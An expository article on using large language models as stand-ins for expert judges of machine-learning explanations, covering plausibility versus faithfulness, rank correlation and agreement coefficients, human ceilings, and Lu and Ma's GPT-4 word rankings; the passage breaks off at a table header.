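# Using a large language model as a proxy for expert judgement when evaluating explanations: agreement, rank correlation and circularity

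## Why a language model is asked to stand in for an expert

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why an AI system produced a given output. Its methods give explanations such as a list of the words that mattered most, a change to the input that would have altered the result, or a sentence or two of reasons. Different methods can explain the same output very differently, so researchers need a way to judge which explanations are good. Traditionally they ask people, preferably experts in the subject. A growing number of researchers now use a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 instead, and they usually justify this by reporting how closely the model's answers match those of a few humans.

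Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, use a fragment of a film review, "something the true film buff will enjoy", which is labelled positive. A classifier assigns the label, an explanation method ranks the seven words by their influence on that decision, and someone must then judge whether the ranking is good. This judgement matters because methods disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to one classifier and one review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. Lu and Ma wanted professional rankings to compare their methods with, but remarked that such human explanations are hard to obtain, so they had GPT-4 write the rankings. For the fragment above, GPT-4 put "enjoy" first and "the" last.

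This arrangement involves four roles. The *explained model* is the AI system whose output needs explaining, here the review classifier. The *explainer* is the method or model that produces the explanation, here the method that ranks the words. The *human expert* is the person who would ideally judge the explanation. The *proxy judge* is the language model that researchers use instead.

### Kinds of explanation

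A ranking of words by influence is based on a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores each part of the input for its effect on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two common methods for computing these scores. LIME makes many copies of the input with words left out at random, runs the model being explained on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

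Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used method SHAP on them. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Suppose a classifier's probability that a review is positive is 0.50 given no words, 0.80 given only "enjoy", 0.60 given only "true", and 0.96 given both. "Enjoy" contributes 0.30 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.33. "True" contributes 0.10 or 0.16, so its value is 0.13. The two values add up to 0.46, the difference between 0.50 and 0.96. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others they consider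 desirable.

A *counterfactual explanation* specifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to be different but nothing about how the system works internally.

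*Free-text reasons* are explanations in ordinary sentences. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written reasons to a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and built models that write their own reasons. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reprints a typical one: a man who leans over a pickup truck must be touching it. Today's language models will produce such reasons for their own answers on request, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a self-explanation. The explained model and the explainer are then the same system. If the proxy judge comes from the same model family, it shares that system's habits and errors. This is one source of *circularity*, a dependence between the judge and what it judges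 that can raise the score without any gain in quality.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be good in two senses, and much of the difficulty with proxy judges comes from confusing them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the explained model to its output.

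Bastings and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which some classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to ignore most of the text whenever it contained an explicit rating such as "7 / 10". If such a classifier relied on the rating at the end of a long, warm review, a faithful ranking would put "7 / 10" at the top, but nearly every reader would think a ranking with "wonderful" and "moving" at the top was correct.

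An explanation can also look wrong because it accurately describes a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The explanation looked absurd because the classifier relied on irrelevant words. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who marked explanations down for looking odd would have marked this one down, even though it exposed the fault.

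Schuff and colleagues make the same distinction with a thought experiment. They imagine an explanation that is both convincing and faithful to a system A, then replace A with a system B that decides differently, keeping the explanation word for word. Readers will find the explanation just as convincing, since nothing in front of them has changed, but it is no longer faithful.

An expert who reads an explanation can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. The same argument applies to a proxy judge that has only the text the expert would have read. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the explained model, such as deleting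 the words that an explanation ranks highest and observing whether the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing that judge could receive. Self-explanations carry this risk in particular. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe them as highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text, and partly because a model has no access to the process that generated its answer.

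Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. This is why researchers want experts to judge explanations, and why a proxy that reacts as a layperson would cannot replace the doctor. Qualified people can also explain the same case differently. Annotators who decide whether a post is hate speech can reach different labels for different, defensible reasons, so a single reference explanation may record only one of several valid views.

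### Levels of evaluation and the shortage of experts

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded* evaluation, domain experts carry out the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher measures how well they do. In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people carry out a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, which is called forward simulation. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the explanation's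 quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly when experiments with people have already shown that the type of model is interpretable, when the method is immature, or when human experiments would be unethical.

A proxy judge fits awkwardly into Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. It belongs on the functional level because no person takes part, but it is meant to produce the verdict that an experiment on one of the human levels would have produced. By their reasoning, like other stand-ins, it needs a prior experiment showing that its judgements track those of the people it replaces.

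Experiments with experts also have limits, because they measure whether an explanation is useful, not whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the explained model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, rely on the model when it was right, and perform better, although none of the highlights had anything to do with the model's reasoning. For many purposes, though, usefulness is what a researcher most wants to measure.

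Evaluating explanations with domain experts is expensive, because experts have long training and expect to be paid accordingly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, note that studies with experts or lay people also take time and require ethical approval. Most papers on explainable AI report no such study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms for human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of these, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people. The figure is probably too low, since the search missed papers that mention their user study only in the body. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from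 leading conferences evaluated with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7 per cent.

The studies that did involve people often had few participants or unsuitable ones. Some of the 128 papers relied on two or three domain experts, many recruited college students for tools meant for doctors or pilots, and 13 did not report the number of participants. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers often show people only a small subset of the free-text explanations they generate, because annotation takes time and money.

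The same shortage affects the studies that check proxy judges. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which examines explanations for predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights, treats expert evaluation as the gold standard but turns to language models because expert evaluation does not scale to large datasets. It tests whether the models can replace experts by comparing three of them with one legal expert's assessments on ten cases.

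### What researchers ask the proxy judge to do

A language model used as a proxy judge may write the reference answer, score explanations, or act as a participant in a study. It is given different information in each role, so its output can support different conclusions.

In Lu and Ma's design, GPT-4 receives the review and the label and produces a reference ranking of the words. A formula then measures how closely the explainer's ranking resembles it. GPT-4 has no access to the explanation under test or to the classifier, so the comparison measures plausibility, in the sense of agreement with GPT-4's judgement of what a sensible reason is. The design is appealing because one set of reference rankings can be reused for any number of explainers. Lu and Ma used theirs to assess six.

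A proxy judge acting as a scorer reads an explanation and grades it. In *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives an explanation and a description of the task, the data and the type of model being explained. It grades the explanation from 1 to 7 on each of eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and trust calibration, and justifies each grade in writing. The prompt also assigns it the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Eight qualities and four roles make 32 grades per explanation, and few human panels would accept that workload across several datasets and methods. One of the eight qualities is faithfulness, but if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, the scorer can only grade how faithful the explanation looks, because it cannot experiment on the explained model. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not offer the grades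 as a direct substitute for human assessment, and they collected human ratings to check whether the language model finds the same broad differences between methods.

When a language model acts as a participant, it uses an explanation to do a task, and its performance measures how good the explanation is. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the smaller model Mistral-7.2B the measurements of an iris flower and, in two of the three conditions, an explanation of a classifier's decision. The models had to predict the species from the explanation, as 38 people did in the same study. They then rated the explanation on five statements, so they served as both participants and scorers.

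Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested language models on adaptations of five published studies with people. In one of those studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three explanation dashboards to improve a classifier's training data. Each language model got five attempts at the same task, and the researchers repeated the exercise 100 times for each dashboard. This design comes closest to measuring usefulness, but it depends on the language model using an explanation roughly as a person would, and a model can succeed or fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to a clinician.

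Evidence about how well a model does any of these jobs is specific to the model tested. Most studies that compare proxy judges with people used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on the same five studies, and the models differed in how well they reproduced the human results. Poor results from GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence against a current model, and good results from GPT-4 don't establish that a newer model is reliable if nobody has compared it with experts.

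## What rank correlation and agreement coefficients measure

Researchers who use a proxy judge usually defend it with a single number, such as a correlation of 0.8 with a human expert. The meaning of that number depends on the coefficient, the number of items, whether the researchers pooled good and bad explainers, and the level of human agreement they compare it with. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare how two judges rank the same items. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha compare the judges' labels or scores and correct for agreement expected by chance.

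### Two rankings of seven words

For the film review in Lu and Ma's example, GPT-4 ranked the words "enjoy, true, something, film, buff, will, the". Suppose two experts each give the same ranking as GPT-4 except for one swap. Expert A swaps "something" and "buff", and Expert B swaps "enjoy" and "something".

| Word | GPT-4 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| enjoy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| true | 2 | 2 | 2 |
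| something | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| film | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| buff | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| will | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| the | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each item:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Expert A moves two words by two places each, so Σd² is 4 + 4 = 8 and rho is 1 − 48/336 = 0.857.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of items instead:

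τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, and D is the number in opposite orders. Seven words make 21 pairs. GPT-4 and Expert A disagree on three of them ("something" and "film", "something" and "buff", "film" and "buff"), so tau is (18 − 3)/21 = 0.714. The share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, which here is one in seven. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings, so a rho from one study is not comparable with a tau from another.

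Expert B also moves two words by two places and reverses three pairs. His rho and tau with GPT-4 are therefore the same as Expert A's, 0.857 and 0.714, although he disagrees about which word mattered most. Many readers of an explanation look only at the top of the list, and neither coefficient gives the top extra weight.

Lu and Ma also report an overlap rate, the share of words that two rankings have in common among their top k. Their main comparison uses k = 4, where GPT-4 shares three of four words with Expert A and all four with Expert B. Expert B therefore looks like the closer match, even though he rejects GPT-4's top word. The overlap rate shows his disagreement only at k = 1 or k = 2.

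### What chance produces on a short list

If one judge orders n items at random, rho averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For seven words that is about 0.41, and roughly one random ordering in six gives a higher rho. A rho of 0.4 on one text this short is therefore almost no evidence of agreement, and the film reviews and voice-assistant requests that Lu and Ma used average only seven to nine words. Averaging over 80 seven-word texts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05.

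But random order is a low standard. Suppose two judges both put "will" and "the" last, in that order, and shuffle the other five words at random. The expected Σd² falls from 56 to 20, and the expected rho rises from zero to 0.64. Two judges who know only that "will" and "the" carry no sentiment can therefore reach 0.64. A more useful baseline is a simple rule that any competent judge should beat, such as putting function words last.

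*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings, with people who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Each configuration's score was the share of response pairs, among those a worker had rated differently, in which the judge preferred the same response as the worker, with ties counting as half. The best configuration, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.658. A regression that used only the words in the response, without seeing the task, scored 0.643. Unlike most of the language models, the regression had been trained on 36,649 worker ratings, but its score still suggests that a judge can reproduce much of the workers' ordering from surface features.

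### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa applies when two judges sort items into categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable":

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the share of items to which both judges give the same label and Pe is the share they would match by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose an expert and a proxy judge each accept 90 of 100 explanations and give the same label to 90. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. If each accepted 50 and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.80. The same raw agreement can therefore produce very different kappas, depending on how unevenly the judges use the labels.

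Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to numerical scales:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa with the same squared penalty, is common in essay scoring.

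Chance correction can make a judge look worthless when nearly all the labels are the same. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses human votes on whether Alpaca or GPT-3.5 gave the better answer. On the 26 comparisons where the voters were unanimous, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 85 per cent of the time, yet alpha was −0.05. The voters had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92 per cent of these comparisons, so a judge that always chose GPT-3.5 would have agreed with them more often than GPT-4 did. Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely, was 0.77 on the same data. Elangovan and colleagues consider it the better fit when the aim is only to find an overwhelming winner. The negative alpha is a useful warning when the rare label matters, as it does when a few explanations are dangerously wrong.

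Alpha was also designed for raters who are interchangeable and whose mistakes are mostly random. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a language model meets neither condition, because human labels are the standard it is judged against and it repeats its mistakes. When they had Claude 3 Sonnet label the same sentence pairs 20 times, the alpha between its runs was about 0.96, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct.

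### Same order, different scores

Scores can be highly correlated with no exact agreement. Suppose an expert gives four explanations the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a proxy judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho and tau are both 1, but none of the scores match, and Cohen's kappa is −0.23. Quadratic weighted kappa and alpha with squared differences are both about 0.71, because they weight disagreements by size and a constant error of one point is small compared with the spread of the scores.

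An approximation that Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses makes the relation explicit. If r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two sets of scores, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

weighted κ ≈ r × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Pearson's r measures how closely two judges' scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks. Quadratically weighted kappa equals r multiplied by a fraction that is 1 only if both judges' scores have the same mean and the same spread. When r is positive, any difference in either makes kappa lower than r.

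Lyu and Thompson describe a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable. A judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker but accepts none of the three that the worker accepts. The same problem appears in their real data. Twenty-five of the 33 configurations ordered at least 60 per cent of pairs as the workers did, with ties earning half credit, but the configurations' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, compared with the workers' 61.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.23 points lower than the workers on average.

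A correct average score does not guarantee a correct acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average error of the judges, scoring only 0.12 points too high, but its scores clustered near the threshold and it overestimated the acceptance rate by 17.3 percentage points.

Whether a judge must match experts' scores or only their rankings depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know which of two explainers is better needs only the order, which doesn't change if the judge is equally harsh to both. A hospital that wants to withhold explanations below a certain standard needs accurate scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests for both, first requiring a high correlation with human scores and then a kappa close to the average between two humans, which was 0.801.

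The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion drawn from the same set of ratings. Elangovan and colleagues examined SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. For relevance, the scores of G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4, had a rho of 0.53 with the experts' median rating and an alpha of 0.25. By common rules of thumb, this rho is a moderate correlation, but the alpha is too low to accept.

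### Ties on short rating scales

If a judge rates 100 explanations from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a rating. The formulas above for rho and tau assume that there are no ties. With ties, researchers usually give each tied item the average of the ranks it spans and calculate rho as a Pearson correlation between the ranks. For tau they use a variant called tau-b:

τb = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

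P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second judges tie. Suppose an expert scores four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a proxy judge scores them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The proxy ties two of the six pairs and puts the other four in the expert's order. Without the adjustment for ties, tau is 4/6 = 0.67. Tau-b is 0.82, rho is 0.89, and the proxy's accuracy on the pairs it separates is 100 per cent. If a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", readers can't tell which variant it used.

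Leaving out ties overstates the accuracy of a judge that seldom distinguishes between items. In Lyu and Thompson's data, Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly constant scores and separated only 5.1 per cent of the pairs that workers had scored differently. It put 63.1 per cent of those separated pairs in the same order as the workers did. With half credit for each tie, its accuracy falls to 50.7 per cent, barely above guessing.

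Rank correlation also depends on how researchers combine a model's repeated ratings. On SummEval summaries to which all three experts had given the same relevance score, Elangovan and colleagues found a rho of 0.49 between the experts' scores and Claude 3 Sonnet's median rating, and 0.60 with its mean rating. The experts' mean and median are identical on these summaries, so the gain comes entirely from how the researchers combined the model's ratings. A mean can take fractional values and break ties that a median leaves in place. For this reason alone, taking the mean of a proxy judge's scores over several runs should somewhat improve their correlation with whole-number human ratings.

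### One item, many items, many explainers

Researchers who study proxy judges report correlations at three levels, often without stating which one they used. Within one item, they compare two rankings of the parts of a single explanation, as in the seven-word example, and average the result over texts. Across items, the judge and the expert each give every explanation one score, and the researchers correlate the two sets of scores. Across explainers, they first average the scores that each explainer received from the judge and from the expert separately, and then correlate the averages.

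Suppose a good explainer and a poor one each produce four explanations, which an expert and a proxy judge score out of ten:

| Explainer | Expert's scores | Proxy judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 10, 7, 9 |
| Poor | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Rho is zero when calculated separately for each explainer. Pooling all eight explanations gives a rho of 0.76, because both judges score everything from the good explainer above everything from the poor one. Both judges also give the same average scores, 8.5 for the good explainer and 2.5 for the poor one. This proxy judge could choose between the two explainers but would be useless for picking out the better explanations from either of them.

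*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much these choices matter for automatic evaluation of text. It ranks 32 automatic scores, 18 of them from GPT models, by their correlation with human ratings. It does this in 12 ways, combining three coefficients with four ways of grouping the data: pooling everything, correlating within each system, correlating within each input, and correlating system averages. On SummEval, no two of the 12 methods ranked the scores identically, and changing the grouping usually mattered more than changing the coefficient. Pooling everything and using Pearson's r gave the most stable rankings and separated the scores best. That is a reason to pool when comparing proxy judges with one another, but it does not solve the problem in the table, because a pooled correlation can be very stable and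 still mainly reflect the gap between good and poor explainers.

At TREC 2024, a research competition for search systems, the organisers compared human judgements of relevance with those of UMBRELA, a tool based on a language model. Kendall's tau over 75 systems was 0.89, and they concluded that the tool could replace people. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that very weak systems are easy to tell apart and inflate the figure. Removing the bottom 15 systems lowered tau only slightly, to 0.84, but among the top 20 it was 0.51, so people and the tool ordered roughly one pair in four differently. New methods compete with those top systems, so the lower figure is the relevant one for claims of improvement.

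Part of that drop would occur even with an excellent judge, because small random errors are enough to reorder items of similar quality. For this reason, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in several languages, treats agreement within a narrow band of quality as uninformative about a judge's validity. Clarke and Dietz also note that people had judged only 27 of the search queries. The fair comparison is with how well two humans agree on the same narrow set of items.

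Conversely, when most items are easy, raters' scores can correlate highly even if they disagree on the contested items. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners and 26 language models on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 raters agreed on 12 of the answers. On the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two. Two models' scores correlated highly with that examiner's, but only because of the 12 easy answers. On the three contested answers, the models' scores fell between that examiner's and those of the other two.

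Correlations across explainers are also computed from very few points. With the six explainers that Lu and Ma compared, rho would have a standard deviation of 0.45 if the orderings were random. Schuff and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations from 15 question-answering systems, ten real and five artificial, which is still a small number for this purpose. The correlation can also be high when the proxy seriously misjudges one system. In *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess scientific connections, human and proxy scores for 12 systems correlated at 0.958, but human reviewers gave one of those systems an average of 3.48 out of 5 and the proxy gave it 2.25.

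### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with each other, so we can't expect a proxy judge to match them perfectly. The sensible target is the *human ceiling*, the agreement that another comparable expert would reach with them on the same items. Researchers often estimate this ceiling with the correlation between two experts, but that estimate is too low when they compare the model with the experts' average.

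Averaging cancels some of each expert's random error, so the average score is easier to predict than any single expert's score. Suppose each expert's score is the explanation's true quality plus an independent error, all experts have the same error variance, and scores are scaled so that each expert's scores have variance 1. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' scores.

- The covariance of a third expert with each of the first two is r, so her covariance with their average is also r.
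- The variance of the average is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2.
- A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so hers with the average is r / √((1 + r)/2) = r√(2/(1 + r)).

Since r is less than 1, this is always higher than r. For an average of k experts, the same steps give r√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)). A perfect judge, whose scores equal the true quality, would have a correlation of √(2r/(1 + r)) with the average of two experts.

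| Correlation between two experts | Third expert against the average of two | New expert against the average of five | Perfect judge against the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

If two experts correlate with each other at 0.60 and a proxy judge correlates with their average at 0.65, the judge has done slightly worse than a third expert would be expected to do, even though its correlation is higher than the one between the two experts.

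Uto derived these ceilings for essay scoring, where the same mistake is common. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the average quadratic weighted kappa between two raters was 0.501. A model built on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, reached 0.538 against the raters' average. That is higher than 0.501 but lower than the 0.577 that another human rater would reach. A stronger scoring system reached 0.685, though on a different split of the essays. A judge can exceed the human ceiling because it may make smaller random errors than a single person does. The limit for a perfect judge was 0.816.

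The formula also came close to the correlation measured in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), which used fluency scores that 80 trained raters had given to second-language speakers. The formula predicted that one rater would correlate at 0.60 with the consensus, and the measured value was 0.62.

A mismatched comparison can easily be mistaken for validation. *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, had three people rate 30 responses. It reports Krippendorff's alpha between the three people, 0.65 for the hardest quality, next to each model's rho with the people's average. It treats the models as validated because every rho is significant at the 1 per cent level, but with 30 responses a rho only has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at that level. That is well below the 0.74 or so that a fourth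 person would reach against the average, if an alpha of 0.65 roughly equals the correlation between two people.

Researchers can avoid the formula by scoring the model and the experts against the same kind of target. With two experts, they can correlate the model with each expert separately and compare the result with the correlation between the experts. With three or more, they can correlate each expert with the average of the others, then correlate the model with those same averages. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses such a leave-one-out figure for the typical person and a separate, stricter ceiling for an ideal model. It notes that real models sometimes exceed either figure through sampling noise.

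### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that errors are independent. Uto notes that raters may share a bias, in which case an ideal model would fall short of the calculated limit. If all the experts in a hospital overrate long explanations, a new colleague who does the same would still match their average as well as the formula predicts, but a judge that measured true quality would not.

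Discussion between experts creates a similar dependence. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second. Alpha between them rose from 0.41 to 0.71. An outsider who worked alone would probably agree with them less closely than that.

Experts may also differ in how noisy their ratings are, and some explanations may be harder to rate than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest correlation a perfect judge could reach when the noise varies in this way. The derivation applies to Pearson's r and is only approximate for rho or tau. A small sample also makes this ceiling very uncertain. If two experts correlate at 0.6 on ten explanations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for r runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. A study with only one expert cannot estimate the correlation between experts.

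The most serious assumption behind these coefficients is that all the raters are measuring the same quality. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the SummEval summaries, and Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared both groups' ratings with those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

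Both panels were consistent enough to pass the usual reliability checks, and the calculated limit for a perfect judge was about 0.9 for the crowdworkers. These checks therefore did not reveal that the two groups were responding to different things. Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' scores depended on which news article a summary covered but hardly at all on which system had written it. A reported correlation with human ratings is therefore incomplete unless the paper identifies who gave the ratings.

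### How disagreement among raters hides a judge's errors

A judge can look better when the experts are less certain. If two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them. Suppose two experts agree on 50 of 100 explanations. A coin flip would also match each expert on about 50, so the coin would appear to be as good as an expert. If the experts agreed on 90, the coin would still match each of them on only about 50 and would look clearly worse. Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a simulated random labeller.

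They found a similar pattern in MNLI, a collection in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Over all the sentence pairs, alpha between the people was 0.70. Alpha between their majority label and the majority label of Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.72, so the model looked slightly better than a person. Elangovan and colleagues then split the data by how far the five people had agreed:

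| Sentence pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and model majorities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model's apparent advantage comes entirely from the pairs on which people disagreed. Part of that advantage is the ceiling problem again, because the model's score compares one majority with another, while the human score compares individuals with individuals. Human agreement on the unanimous pairs is 1.00 only because the researchers selected them for unanimity, and a sixth person would not have matched all of them. The more telling result is that the model contradicted the unanimous verdict of five people on 11 per cent of those pairs. For explanations of medical or legal decisions, errors on clear cases are the most worrying, and an overall coefficient can hide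 them.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. For matters of perception, where people may legitimately differ, they propose comparing whole distributions of ratings. They group the items by median human rating and measure how far the judge's ratings in each group differ from the human ones, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. A plot of the same groups showed that one judge, Mistral Large, never rated a summary's coherence 1 and almost never rated it 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24 per cent of the summaries. This could not be seen from its alpha of 0.49. Comparing distributions can also miss errors, since a judge that is badly wrong about a few items can still produce roughly the right distribution.

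## Studies in which GPT-4 writes the expert's word ranking

Researchers in explainable AI often assume that making explanations more faithful makes them less plausible. Lu and Ma tested this by measuring both qualities on the same explanations. They measured faithfulness by experimenting on the classifiers, and plausibility by comparing the explanations with GPT-4's word rankings. In a trial, GPT-4's rankings had agreed fairly well with one researcher's.

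### How Lu and Ma built the reference rankings

Lu and Ma trained two classifiers, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, for each of three tasks. In SST-2, the classifier decides whether an excerpt from a film review is positive or negative. In SNIPS, it decides which of seven kinds of request a user is making to a voice assistant. In 20 Newsgroups, it identifies the topic of a message from an internet discussion group. The classifiers were right on 90 to 98 per cent of test texts in the first two tasks and on about 74 per cent in the third.

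Six explainers then scored the words. Shapley values and LIME change the text and observe the output. Two gradient methods, input × gradient and integrated gradients, calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Two attention methods, raw attention and attention rollout, use the weights the classifier applies when it combines information from different words.

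Lu and Ma gave GPT-4 the text and the label and asked it to rank all the words by their contribution to that label, from the most positive to the most negative. For film reviews, they told it to rank the words "based on your understanding", and for voice-assistant requests, they told it to treat itself as a human. Because the newsgroup messages were longer, at 24 to 29 words on average, GPT-4 listed only the words that most supported the topic, and Lu and Ma treated the rest as unimportant.

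GPT-4 had no information about how the classifier worked, so its ranking can measure only plausibility. If BERT and RoBERTa gave a review the same label for different reasons, GPT-4 would have had the same information about both, and one ranking could not be faithful to both.

### The comparison with one researcher

To check GPT-4, a researcher in natural language processing ranked the words in about half of the short texts. Lu and Ma report the average rho between the two sets of rankings:

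| Task | Classifier | Texts in the study | Texts checked | Average rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
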